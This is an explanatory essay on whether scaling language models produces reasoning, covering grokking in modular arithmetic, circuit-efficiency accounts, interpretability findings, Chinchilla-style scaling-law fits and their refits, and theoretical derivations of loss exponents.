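Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) had discovered this delayed jump and named it in the title of their paper, *Grokking*. In their most extreme example, a two-layer transformer learned division modulo 97 from half of all possible cases. It fitted the training data within 1,000 steps but needed nearly a million to do equally well on the other half.

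A delayed jump in test performance doesn't by itself show that a network has learned to reason, so evidence for a general procedure has to come from the weights. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found the same delay in linear regression. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on images and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. They think it arises because training loss and test loss depend differently on the overall size of the weights.

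Nanda and colleagues found that their network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by adding their angles. With 113 positions, one step is 360/113 = 3.19 degrees. The number 70 lies at 223.0 degrees and 60 at 191.2 degrees. Their sum is 414.2 degrees, a full turn plus 54.2 degrees, which is the position of 17.

The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle, not the angle itself, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

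cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B

For 70 and 60, the first line gives 0.717 − 0.132 = 0.585 and the second gives 0.811, which are the cosine and sine of 54.2 degrees. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The correct answer, 17, scores 1, but 18 is only 3.19 degrees away and scores 0.998, which is too close for a confident choice.

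The trained network avoids this by using five circles. Adding 1 moves a number 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 positions, depending on the circle. If all five circles count equally, the correct answer, 17, scores 5 in total, while 18 scores about −2. Because 113 is prime, no wrong answer lines up exactly with the right one on any of the circles.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by altering the network. When they kept only the components of its final scores belonging to the five circles, the loss fell by 70 per cent, so the other components had been slightly harmful. When they removed the ten signals that carry the sines and cosines to the output, the loss rose to 5.27 nats, which is worse than the 4.73 nats from guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

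Because the researchers knew the final method, they could look for it earlier in training. The network memorised for the first 1,400 passes. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the trigonometric circuit grew steadily while accuracy on unseen sums hardly changed. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes this delay to noise from the memorised answers, which drowned out the correct ones. Accuracy jumped only as training removed the memorised answers, between 9,400 and 14,000 passes. The parity experiments of Barak and colleagues also found gradual progress hidden behind a sudden change in accuracy.

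For this task, steps 1 to 3 of the argument hold. Suitable weights exist, gradient descent reached them from a random start, and the procedure works on cases that were not in the training data. This refutes the claim that gradient descent can only memorise. It doesn't show that training finds every procedure of similar length, and Power and colleagues report a counterexample. Their transformers learned several formulas modulo 97, but for x³ + xy² + y they only memorised the training cases, even when these made up 95 per cent of all cases. The researchers stopped training after 100,000 steps, so longer training might have succeeded.

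The method a network finds also depends on its design. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating network that learned to add from pictures. But *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention can solve modular addition with algorithms that don't use these identities.

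### Why the memorised answers disappear

A lookup table and the trigonometric method both fit the training sums perfectly, so prediction error alone can't explain why one replaces the other. Nanda and colleagues trained with weight decay, which adds a penalty for large weights:

total loss = prediction loss + α × ½ × (sum of squared weights)

The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Varma, Shah and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces confident answers with small weights. A memorising circuit needs more weight for every example it stores, while a general circuit needs the same amount however many examples there are.

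Suppose, with invented numbers, that memorising adds 0.3 to the sum of squared weights for each example, while the general circuit adds 400 regardless of the number of examples. With 1,000 examples, memorising adds 300, which is less than the general circuit adds. The two are equal at about 1,333 examples. With 3,830 examples, memorising adds 1,149, and training can lower the total loss by shifting weight to the general circuit. The network memorises first because the general circuit takes longer to form.

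Varma and colleagues used the theory to predict a previously unreported effect, which they call ungrokking. They trained a network on all the sums and then continued training on a small subset. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other sums fell from 100 per cent to nearly zero, although no training example contradicted the general method. As predicted, the size at which this happened did not depend on the strength of weight decay. They also trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 sums, close to the point where the two circuits should be equally efficient. At least six ended with a mixture of the two circuits and middling accuracy on unseen sums.

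These predictions are impressive, but the account is incomplete. Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step example. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that gradient descent may itself favour efficient circuits to some extent. They also don't know why general circuits form more slowly.

Quintin Pope (2022), in *Hypothesis*, proposed an explanation in which weight decay helps but isn't essential. In his account, each training example strengthens the circuits that predict it correctly. A circuit that handles 1,000 examples is strengthened 1,000 times as often as one that handles a single example, and updates for the other examples erode the narrow circuit. Pope expected narrow circuits to merge gradually into broader ones. He thought this was probably true but had not tested it.

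Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote the circuit-efficiency paper, objected that this process should operate in every network, whereas grokking is rare. He thought gradual merging probably does describe most networks, including language models, and that grokking happens when a network has nothing useful to learn between memorising and the true rule. He thought the switch is slow because a network that already fits its training data has tiny gradients. If so, raising the learning rate once grokking begins should speed it up.

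Tom Lieberum tried this. For modular addition, a tenfold increase shortened the grokking stage from about 1,700 steps to 150. For combining permutations, no increase helped, and for modular division, a fivefold increase at that point destroyed the progress already made. Shah accepted that his prediction had failed, but this doesn't confirm Pope's account, because the experiments didn't measure whether narrow circuits merge. Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues have since proposed a similar mechanism for language models in *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition*, in which examples that push the weights in the same direction produce solutions that generalise.

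Believers in scaling can cite the circuit-efficiency account to argue that more data should favour general methods, because memorising more cases requires larger weights. But Varma and colleagues point out that this explanation of grokking assumes there are no circuits between pure memorising and the complete general method. Language allows many intermediate solutions, such as rules that work for most sentences or for numbers of a certain size.

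### Circuits found in language models

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model released in 2024. They built a substitute for parts of the model from more interpretable units called features, and followed how the features influenced each other on a given prompt. They then checked the result by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

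In one prompt, Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered Sacramento. If the model had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin, the replacement would not have changed its answer in this way, so the model was combining two facts. The researchers also traced a direct path from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step one.

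The model used parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One estimated the approximate sum, and another used the 6 and the 9 to determine that the last digit must be 5. If the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, only 95 ends in 5. The last-digit features were also active in text that was not about arithmetic, including a citation where the model had to work out a year from a journal's volume number. This is evidence that the model reuses these features across tasks, which a table of memorised sums would not allow. When asked how it got its answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, not the parallel paths found by tracing.

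The evidence from Lindsey and colleagues is less complete than the evidence for modular addition. They obtained satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and each tracing explains one prompt. For modular addition, Nanda and colleagues could check their account against all 12,769 sums.

### How size changes the reasoning inside

If scaling reliably produces reasoning circuits, larger networks should acquire them more readily. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this for two kinds of reasoning, using invented facts. Compositional reasoning chains known relations. For example, someone who knows that Alice is the mother of Carol's father can infer that Alice is Carol's grandmother. Analogical reasoning matches items that play the same role in different settings, such as the sun in the solar system and the nucleus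 in an atom.

The task has two groups of ten items with the same pattern of relations. The model trains on most of the matching pairs, then has to name the partner of an item whose pair it has not seen. The transformers learned to chain relations first and to draw analogies later. Increasing the width consistently improved chaining but did not consistently improve analogy. Models of width 64 almost never solved the analogies, models of width 128 and 256 were more likely to solve them, and models of width 512 had more difficulty than those two.

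Minegishi and colleagues warn against reading this as a limit on large networks. Deeper models also did worse at first, but recovered after a change in learning rate. The test is also small, with only ten matching pairs under the default settings, one of them kept for testing, and three runs averaged for each result. The evidence is firmer that analogy depends heavily on the training conditions. Mild weight decay made it appear sooner, but a weight decay of 1, the value Nanda and colleagues used for modular addition, prevented it. Other optimiser settings also differed, so the two experiments are not directly comparable, but no single set of training conditions seems to favour every kind of general circuit.

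When the models succeeded, they used a form of vector addition. Training arranged the two groups in the same shape, so one fixed shift carried every item to its partner. If three items lie at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the partners of the first two lie at (5, 5) and (6, 5), the shift is (5, 5) and the third partner should be at (5, 6). Minegishi and colleagues found signs of a similar alignment in the pretrained language models Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It appeared in the later layers as the correct answer became more probable. They describe most of this evidence as correlational.

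Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, compared the internal states of two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, over more than 25,000 chains of thought. For legal problems, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95 per cent of the variation fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger. For mathematics it stayed at 501, and for science it fell only from 237 to 235. Anderson concludes that scale reorganises some kinds of reasoning and leaves others unchanged. These results should be treated with caution because the paper is a single-author company preprint. The two models also come from different releases, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, so they differ in more than size. Nor can the procedure a model uses be determined from the number of dimensions, and a model could become better at mathematics without that number changing.

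### Shortcuts in place of general methods

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin, Anja Reusch and colleagues studied how four language models, including Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, do simple arithmetic. They found a sparse set of units that each respond to a narrow numerical pattern and raise the probability of certain answers. For 47 + 85, one unit might favour answers between 125 and 140 and another answers ending in 2, and only 132 fits both. Switching off the units associated with a problem reduced accuracy on it more than switching off other such units. In a model whose training history was available, these heuristics were the main source of correct answers from early in training. The model did not later switch to a general algorithm, as happens in grokking.

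Partial rules can be enough if together they cover every case, including kinds that are rare in training. The modular-addition network also combines several imperfect scores, one from each circle, and its result is correct for every sum.

The language model Gemma 2 2B relies on different connections for different kinds of addition problems. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight. For each subtask, Sun ranked the model's connections by how much disabling them changed its performance, then compared the rankings. The subtasks fell into about five families that relied on different connections. Problems with a longer first number belonged to a different family from those with a longer second number. Swapping the two lengths could change accuracy by more than 20 percentage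 points, even though the order of the numbers doesn't affect their sum.

The number of families depends on how similar two rankings must be to count as the same. With a looser threshold, all 64 subtasks form one family, so the model shares some machinery across them. The difference in accuracy doesn't depend on the threshold. Sun argues that a model learning a separate method for each input length must eventually fail, because it can hold only finitely many methods. He also found that prompting the model to write out its steps can make its circuits more consistent.

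Shortcuts can also replace step-by-step processes. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), Bingbin Liu, Jordan Ash and colleagues studied simple machines that read one symbol at a time. They proved that a transformer can often track such a machine's state with far fewer layers than the machine takes steps, as in the pairing method for permutations. The shallow transformers they trained to do this were nearly perfect on sequences like those in training but unreliable when the distribution of symbols changed.

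Parity shows how this can happen. A network can count the ones in a string and then learn which totals are odd, without updating its answer bit by bit. About 96 per cent of random 100-bit strings contain between 40 and 60 ones, so training provides almost no evidence about whether a total of 80 is odd or even. A network that updates its answer one bit at a time would handle such a string correctly. Liu, Ash and colleagues found that training a model to write out each state and concentrate on recent states made it much more robust.

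In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa, Peter Chang and colleagues asked whether accurate prediction leads a network to the law behind its data. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted later positions very well. Then they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets and searched for a formula that described its answers. The result did not match Newton's law, under which doubling the distance between two bodies reduces the force to a quarter, and it changed with the sample of solar systems they used. The network may still have contained the law in some form that the extra training failed to use, but a network that had been computing forces all along should have learned the new task easily. Kepler's ellipses also predict the positions of planets without any law of force, but unlike Newton's law, they don't apply to a stone dropped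 from a tower.

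## Deriving how prediction error falls with scale

Step 4 of the argument requires the loss to fall fast enough with parameters, data and computation to reach the necessary level at an affordable cost. Researchers have better measurements for this step than for any other. They have fitted formulas to the losses of hundreds of language models and tried to derive those formulas from first principles.

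### The fitted laws of 2020 and 2022

Jared Kaplan and colleagues made such formulas well known with *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). One of their laws gives the loss as a function of C, the number of arithmetic operations in training, provided that developers divide C well between a larger network and more data:

loss ∝ C^(−0.052)

This is a power law, so multiplying C by a given factor always multiplies the loss by the same amount. Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 0.89, and a thousand times multiplies it by 0.70. This agrees with Branwen's estimate that a thousandfold increase would cut GPT-3's loss by about 30 per cent.

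Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times as much computation to make the network 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Several developers then trained very large models, including DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher, on about 300 billion tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and concluded that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as many tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

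Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the 2020 advice partly to Kaplan and colleagues' use of one schedule for every model's learning rate, which developers lower gradually during training. A model partway through a long schedule has a higher loss than one that has finished a shorter schedule on the same data, so using a single schedule could skew comparisons between amounts of data. But in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Tomer Porian and colleagues found that the 2022 result does not depend on carefully lowering the learning rate. They traced the disagreement to other causes, including a long warm-up of the learning rate, large batches and a count of operations that left out the network's output layer. These errors nearly cancelled in the curve of loss against computation, so the 2020 curve could look right even though the advice from the same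 experiments was wrong.

### A worked calculation

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the following formula to their results:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The published fit gives E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. The terms correspond roughly to Bottou and Bousquet's sources of error. E is the loss of the best possible predictor, and A / N^α is the approximation error. B / D^β combines estimation and optimisation error, because fewer tokens mean both a smaller sample and fewer training steps.

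Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Raising 70 billion to the power 0.34 gives about 4,870, so the parameter term is 406.4 / 4,870 = 0.083. Raising 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 gives about 2,520, so the data term is 410.7 / 2,520 = 0.163. The predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94 nats per token.

If N and D are both ten times larger, the computation rises a hundredfold, from 5.9 × 10^23 to 5.9 × 10^25 operations, because training takes about 6 × N × D operations. The parameter term shrinks by a factor of 10^0.34 = 2.19, to 0.038, and the data term by a factor of 10^0.28 = 1.91, to 0.086. The predicted loss is then 1.81, and the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the correct token rises from 14.4 to 16.3 per cent. The extra computation removes half of the loss above E, and another hundredfold increase would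 remove half of the remainder.

These constants turned out to be wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI recovered the losses of 240 training runs from the colours of the points in a published graph, and found that the published formula fitted those losses badly. This was partly because of rounding. The unrounded β was 0.2849, and using 0.28 instead makes the data term about 13 per cent too large at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program also had a bug, which one of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed. It averaged the errors over runs instead of adding them up, which made it stop too early.

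The table repeats the calculation with each set of constants. The last column shows how much more computation than Chinchilla's would bring the loss within 0.01 nats of E if parameters and data grow equally.

| Constants | E | Loss at Chinchilla's size | Loss at ten times both | Computation to come within 0.01 of E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, as published | 1.69 | 1.94 | 1.81 | 2.5 billion times |
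| 2022, unrounded | 1.69 | 1.92 | 1.81 | 1 billion times |
| Refit of 2024 | 1.82 | 1.97 | 1.89 | 5 million times |

At sizes near those in the experiments, the three fits differ by only a few hundredths of a nat, but far outside that range their estimates of the compute required differ by a factor of 500. Using the formula to estimate how much compute general intelligence would take means extrapolating that far.

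The refit supports the main practical conclusion of 2022. It implies about 20 tokens per parameter, as Chinchilla had, while the faulty fit implied about 70. However, it does not support the precision that Hoffmann and colleagues claimed. Their range for how fast the best network size grows with computation was so narrow that, by Besiroglu and colleagues' calculation, it would have required about 600,000 training runs. A second reconstruction of the data, in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026), also gave a range more than forty times wider than the published one and again supported growing parameters and data equally.

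### What the floor means

The constant E is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches. If a story reports the toss of a fair coin, even the best predictor loses 0.69 nats on the word "heads". The entropy of the text is the average of this unavoidable loss over all tokens. This entropy depends on the kind of text and how developers divide it into tokens, so floors from different experiments are not directly comparable. Under the 2020 power law, which had no floor, the loss would eventually fall toward zero, which is impossible for real text.

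Nobody has measured E directly. Its value comes from extending the fitted curve below the lowest loss in the data, and it is sensitive to the fit. The refit raised E by 0.13 nats, about as much as a hundredfold increase in computation lowers the loss in the worked example. The published constants give the larger model a loss of 1.81, slightly below the refitted floor of 1.82, which has a standard error of 0.03.

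We also can't determine from the fit whether E consists only of entropy. Suppose that transformers trained in the usual way never learned some rare kind of reasoning, at any size, and that this raised their average loss by 0.01 nats. The loss would still follow the same kind of curve, with E higher by 0.01. Hoffmann and colleagues say that E should correspond to the entropy of natural text, but a good fit doesn't confirm this interpretation.

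Even the form of the equation is open to question. Hoffmann and colleagues add separate terms for parameters and data, so the benefit of more parameters does not depend on the amount of data. *Skaling* (2026) lets the two interact. On one large set of training runs, this reduced extrapolation error for larger models by about two-thirds but barely improved the most distant predictions.

### Derivations from the structure of data

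A fitted curve can stop holding at any point beyond the measurements it was fitted to. A derivation would give the conditions under which it continues to hold. Most attempted derivations attribute the power law in the loss to some regularity in the training data.

In 2020 Utkarsh Sharma and Kaplan proposed a geometric argument. An example may consist of thousands of numbers but really vary in only a few independent ways. Mathematicians then say that the data lie on a surface, or manifold, of dimension d. A network of the usual kind divides the manifold into regions and fits a nearly straight function in each. If d = 2, halving the width of the regions takes four times as many of them. The gap between a smooth function and a straight piece shrinks with the square of the width, so it falls to a quarter, and the squared error falls to a sixteenth. Four times the parameters thus give a sixteenth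 of the excess loss (the loss above the floor), an exponent of 2. In general the argument predicts

excess loss ∝ N^(−4/d)

The bound of DeVore, Howard and Micchelli gives the same rate for r = 2, but with d as the number of inputs. Yasaman Bahri and colleagues extended the argument to the amount of data, since more examples also cover the manifold more finely. An exponent of 0.34 would require d to be about 12, and halving the width of the regions would then take 4,096 times as many regions. The dimension of text is unclear because tokens are discrete symbols, so researchers have to estimate d from the internal representations of a trained network.

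Alexander Maloney, Daniel Roberts and James Sully (2022) instead assumed that the data vary in a huge number of directions, with the variance along the i-th direction falling as i^(−(1+α)). These variances are called the spectrum. In their model, a network with N fixed random features captures roughly the first N directions, and the excess loss comes from the rest. For α = 1/3, the variances beyond the first 1,000 directions add up to about 0.3, and those beyond the first 8,000 to about 0.15. Multiplying the number of features by eight therefore halves the excess loss, which corresponds to an exponent of 1/3. The loss falls with the same exponent as the amount of data grows. The refitted exponents, 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data, are consistent with this. Maloney and colleagues could solve the model exactly because its features do not change during training, a limitation it shares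 with the neural tangent kernel.

Eric Michaud, Ziming Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that what a network learns consists of discrete skills, or "quanta", each of which it either has or lacks. They assumed that the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+α)) and that networks learn common skills first. If the number of skills grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the excess loss falls as N^(−α). Data help less, because a rare skill appears in few examples. With α = 1/3, eight times the parameters allow eight times as many skills, but eight times the data allow only 8^(3/4) = 4.8 times as many. The data exponent is therefore smaller:

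data exponent = α / (1 + α)

A parameter exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25, which is close to the 0.28 published in 2022. In the refit, the parameter exponent of 0.35 implies a data exponent of 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.37, with a standard error of 0.02.

The skills account does explain how abrupt changes can add up to a smooth curve, since thousands of skills can appear at different times. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) connects the abrupt changes to the smooth curve in modern language models by tracking how they learn individual tokens. This supports stepwise learning, but not the assumed skill frequencies. Nobody has a list of the skills needed to predict text, so researchers can't count how often each one is needed. If they infer α from the loss curve instead, they redescribe the curve without predicting it.

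Under Zipf's law, the k-th most common word in a language has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) derives how the excess loss depends on network width, vocabulary size and the exponent of this law. Its predictions closely match experiments on two collections of English text. But a bigram model predicts each token from only the one before it, so it leaves out nearly everything that makes language hard to predict.

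### Predicting the exponent from measured text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete derivation for real language. It predicts how fast the loss falls as the amount of training text grows, when the network is large enough and trained for long enough that only the amount of data limits it. The prediction uses two measured properties of the text and no adjustable constants.

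One property is how quickly the connection between tokens weakens with distance. If the name Lily appears in a children's story, it is more likely than usual to appear again twenty tokens later, and slightly more likely two hundred tokens later. For each distance n, Cagnetta and colleagues counted how often every pair of tokens occurs n places apart, subtracted what the tokens' separate frequencies would predict, and measured the strongest pattern in the resulting table. Its strength falls as

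correlation at distance n ∝ n^(−β)

This β has nothing to do with the β of Hoffmann and colleagues. The other property is the entropy H(n), the loss of the best possible predictor that sees only the previous n tokens. It approaches its own floor as

H(n) − H(∞) ∝ n^(−γ)

The derivation then takes three steps:

1. A training set of P tokens gives only an estimate of each correlation, with a random error that shrinks as 1/√P. A network cannot learn to use tokens n places back until n^(−β) is larger than this error. The longest usable distance therefore grows as P^(1/(2β)).
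2. A network that makes good use of every token within that distance has a loss close to H at that distance, which is above the floor by an amount proportional to (distance)^(−γ).
3. Substituting the distance from step 1 gives the law:

excess loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

Cagnetta and colleagues tested this on TinyStories, which contains short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, which contains Wikipedia articles. They trained transformers of about 100 million parameters from scratch on different amounts of each dataset, and checked some larger ones on WikiText. The measured exponents in the table are 95 per cent ranges from fits to the first five and the first eight points of each learning curve.

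| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted exponent γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured exponent, five points | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured exponent, eight points | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

On TinyStories, a hundred times as much text should extend the usable distance by a factor of about 14 and reduce the excess loss by 57 per cent. On WikiText, the factor should be about 12 and the reduction 48 per cent. The theory correctly predicts that the loss falls faster on TinyStories.

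The theory also passes a more detailed test. Cagnetta and colleagues plotted a separate learning curve for each context length n. According to the theory, these curves should coincide after dividing the amount of data by n^(2β) and multiplying the loss by n^γ. They nearly do, with one unexplained exception. For a Llama-style model trained on TinyStories, the curves coincide best with β at about 0.65, well below the measured 0.88.

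The weakest point in the derivation is the assumption that the network learns to make good use of the tokens within the usable distance faster than that distance grows. If it learns more slowly, the speed of that learning sets the exponent instead of the two properties of the text. Cagnetta and colleagues found that the loss for contexts of up to 12 tokens does fall fast enough. But they did not prove that gradient descent on a transformer must behave this way, and they expect shallow networks and methods with fixed features to fail. So the derivation assumes part of what step 2 of the argument has to show.

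γ is hard to measure directly because nobody can count what follows every passage of 16 tokens when nearly all such passages occur at most once. Cagnetta and colleagues therefore estimated H(n) from the losses of trained networks. This isn't circular, since γ describes how the loss changes with context length for a fixed amount of data, while the prediction concerns how it changes with the amount of data. Different network designs also gave consistent values. On WikiText, though, the losses had settled for only the first three context lengths, so γ was estimated from only three points. The correlations in WikiText follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and another beyond that, and the prediction uses only the first.

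In all these experiments the usable distance reached only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Large commercial models train on trillions of tokens and can process more than 100,000 at once. Whether γ stays constant over such distances is uncertain. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) compares entropy with context length in several existing models, and for the Qwen and Llama models, entropy initially appears to fall faster than a power law.

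The theory also predicts only the exponent for data. A cost estimate still needs the multiplying constant B, the floor and the exponent for parameters, and developers depend on fits for all three.

### Whether the data set the exponent at all

Simon and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no framework could yet robustly predict the exponents across realistic settings from the data and the network's design. They credited Cagnetta and colleagues with progress. That group's correct prediction for two small datasets is an advance, but it does not cover realistic settings. No independent group appears to have repeated the test on other text or at a larger scale.

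The data exponents fitted to large models, 0.28 and 0.37, are about twice those that Cagnetta and colleagues predicted and measured. Different text could account for this, because γ and β vary between collections. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue instead that power laws in the data do not determine the exponents of large models at all. They propose the formula

L = L₀ + a / D^(1/3) + b / width + c / depth

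L₀ is the floor on the loss. Only L₀, a, b and c depend on the data and the network's design details. The power of 1/3 comes from softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. When one token is nearly certain, training has to keep raising that token's score to bring its probability closer to 1, while the derivatives shrink. This part of the loss therefore falls as the inverse cube root of training time, which is roughly proportional to D in a single pass through the data. The width term arises because a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with each other. The depth term arises because layers with similar functions average out each other's errors.

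The number of parameters is about 12 × width² × depth. If width and depth grow in proportion, multiplying the parameters by eight doubles both, which halves the last two terms. The exponent for parameters is therefore also 1/3. When parameters and data grow in proportion, a hundredfold increase in computation multiplies the excess loss by 100^(−1/6) ≈ 0.46. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives 0.44 for the worked example.

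Liu and Gore also measured the losses of Pythia, a family of eight open models, at several points in training. Their formula fitted these losses well and also fitted those from Farseer, another set of training runs. When they let the time exponent vary for four of the Pythia models, it was between 0.31 and 0.37. They present universal exponents as a hypothesis and concede that Pythia's narrow range of sizes gives weaker evidence for the width and depth terms. The hypothesis also conflicts with Simon and colleagues, who wrote that the observed exponents do not appear to be simple fractions.

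Liu and Gore suggest that both theories may hold at different stages of training. Early on, a network's predictions are spread over many tokens and the exponent would depend on the text. Later, the predictions become sharply peaked and the exponent would approach 1/3. Training on both TinyStories and WikiText for long enough to see whether their exponents converge could test this. In the existing TinyStories results, the exponent falls away from 1/3 as the data increase, to between 0.149 and 0.175 for the first twelve points. But these models had short context windows, and Cagnetta and colleagues expect the loss to level off once the usable distance approaches the length of the window, so the drop doesn't settle whether Liu and Gore are right.

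### An average over familiar text

Even a proven law would cover only the average loss on text like the training text, as the errors in Bottou and Bousquet's scheme do. In the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, γ and β are properties of a particular text collection, so a theorem about WikiText would give no rate of improvement on kinds of problems that Wikipedia doesn't contain.

The average also doesn't show which tokens the model predicts better. In the worked example, the loss falls by about 0.12 nats per token. A model could achieve this by giving every correct token a probability about 13 per cent higher than before, or by making the probability 3.4 times higher on one token in ten and improving on none of the others. The formula is the same in both cases, so deriving it would not show whether the improvement includes the tokens that take reasoning to predict.

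## Getting from lower prediction error to reasoning ability

Step 5 of the argument is that a model with a low enough loss must be able to reason. *The Scaling Hypothesis* calls this the pretraining thesis and argues that once a model has learned the easy patterns, it can remove its remaining errors only by capturing the reasoning behind the text. In an interview that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin quote, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, similarly said that predicting the next token well enough requires understanding the reality that produced it.

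### Perfect prediction and good prediction

For perfect prediction, the argument is close to a theorem. After any given passage, a model's expected loss above the floor is

excess loss = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the probability that a human writer continues with a token, and q is the probability the model gives it. The sum is never negative, and it is zero only if q equals p for every token. A model with no excess loss would therefore continue any text with the same probabilities as human writers. If people who write out a certain kind of logic puzzle follow it with the right answer 95 per cent of the time, the model would too.

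Failures of understanding may account for very little of a real model's excess loss. Branwen gives the example of a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that guesses between "he" and "she" loses one bit on one character. The sentence has 73 characters, so the average loss rises by 0.014 bits per character. He estimates that subtler mistakes, such as forgetting that a fictional character has died, add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. He concludes that the last bits are the "deepest", meaning that the smallest remaining gains take the most intelligence. He compares these bits to the few unusual decisions in a person's life that matter far more than thousands of routine ones.

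But if understanding lowers the average prediction error so little, a low average is also poor evidence of understanding. Branwen asks how anyone could deny understanding to a model that predicted every string as well as a person, but matching people on average is a much weaker condition. A model could guess at every such pronoun and make up the 0.014 bits by knowing more names and dates than people do.

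Experiments on whether good predictors model the process behind their data give mixed results. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite a network that played the board game Othello and whose internal representation of the board affected its moves. The transformer that predicted planetary orbits accurately, however, did not recover Newton's law.

### What a rare skill is worth to training

In the earlier example, one token in a thousand takes reasoning to predict, and a model without the skill has a loss one nat higher on each of those tokens, for instance because it gives the right token a probability of 33 per cent instead of 90. Learning the skill therefore lowers the average loss by only 0.001 nats. According to the fitted scaling laws, 3 to 4 per cent more computation would lower the loss of a model of Chinchilla's size by the same amount, so a fall of that size is no sign that the model has learned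 to reason.

Researchers could infer reasoning ability from the average loss alone only if the loss came within 0.001 nats of the floor, because a model that failed on all the reasoning tokens could not get that close. Even with the 2024 refit, the most favourable of the three sets of constants, this would take about two trillion times Chinchilla's computation, so nobody can make the inference in practice.

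The skill may still appear much earlier, because even a small share of a very large text contains a lot of evidence. For an ideal learner such as Solomonoff's predictor, a procedure that takes K bits to describe is worth using once it has reduced total prediction loss by K × ln 2 nats. The table applies this threshold to Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens.

| Share of tokens that need the skill | Drop in average loss | Such tokens in training | Longest procedure worth learning |
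|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 0.001 nats | 1.4 billion | 2 billion bits |
| One in a million | 0.000001 nats | 1.4 million | 2 million bits |
| One in a billion | 0.000000001 nats | 1,400 | 2,000 bits |

If a million-bit procedure helps predict one token in a thousand, an ideal learner would adopt it after about 700 million tokens, or 1/2,000 of the training text. If it helps with only one token in a billion, the learner would adopt it only if it were a very short addition to what the model already knows.

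Gradient descent is not an ideal learner, and a network's capacity is limited. If training learns whatever lowers the loss most for the capacity it takes up, the reasoning skill competes with facts for that capacity. A fact that saves five nats on one token in a million lowers the average loss by 0.000005, so 200 such facts lower it by 0.001, as much as the reasoning skill does. Training would learn the skill before these facts if it took up as much capacity as 100 of them, but after them if it took up as much as 1,000. In the second case, a larger network would still learn the skill eventually, provided that gradient descent can reach it in small steps. If the skill resembles a hidden parity, where learning part of it doesn't lower the loss, then how much the complete skill would lower the loss makes no difference to training.

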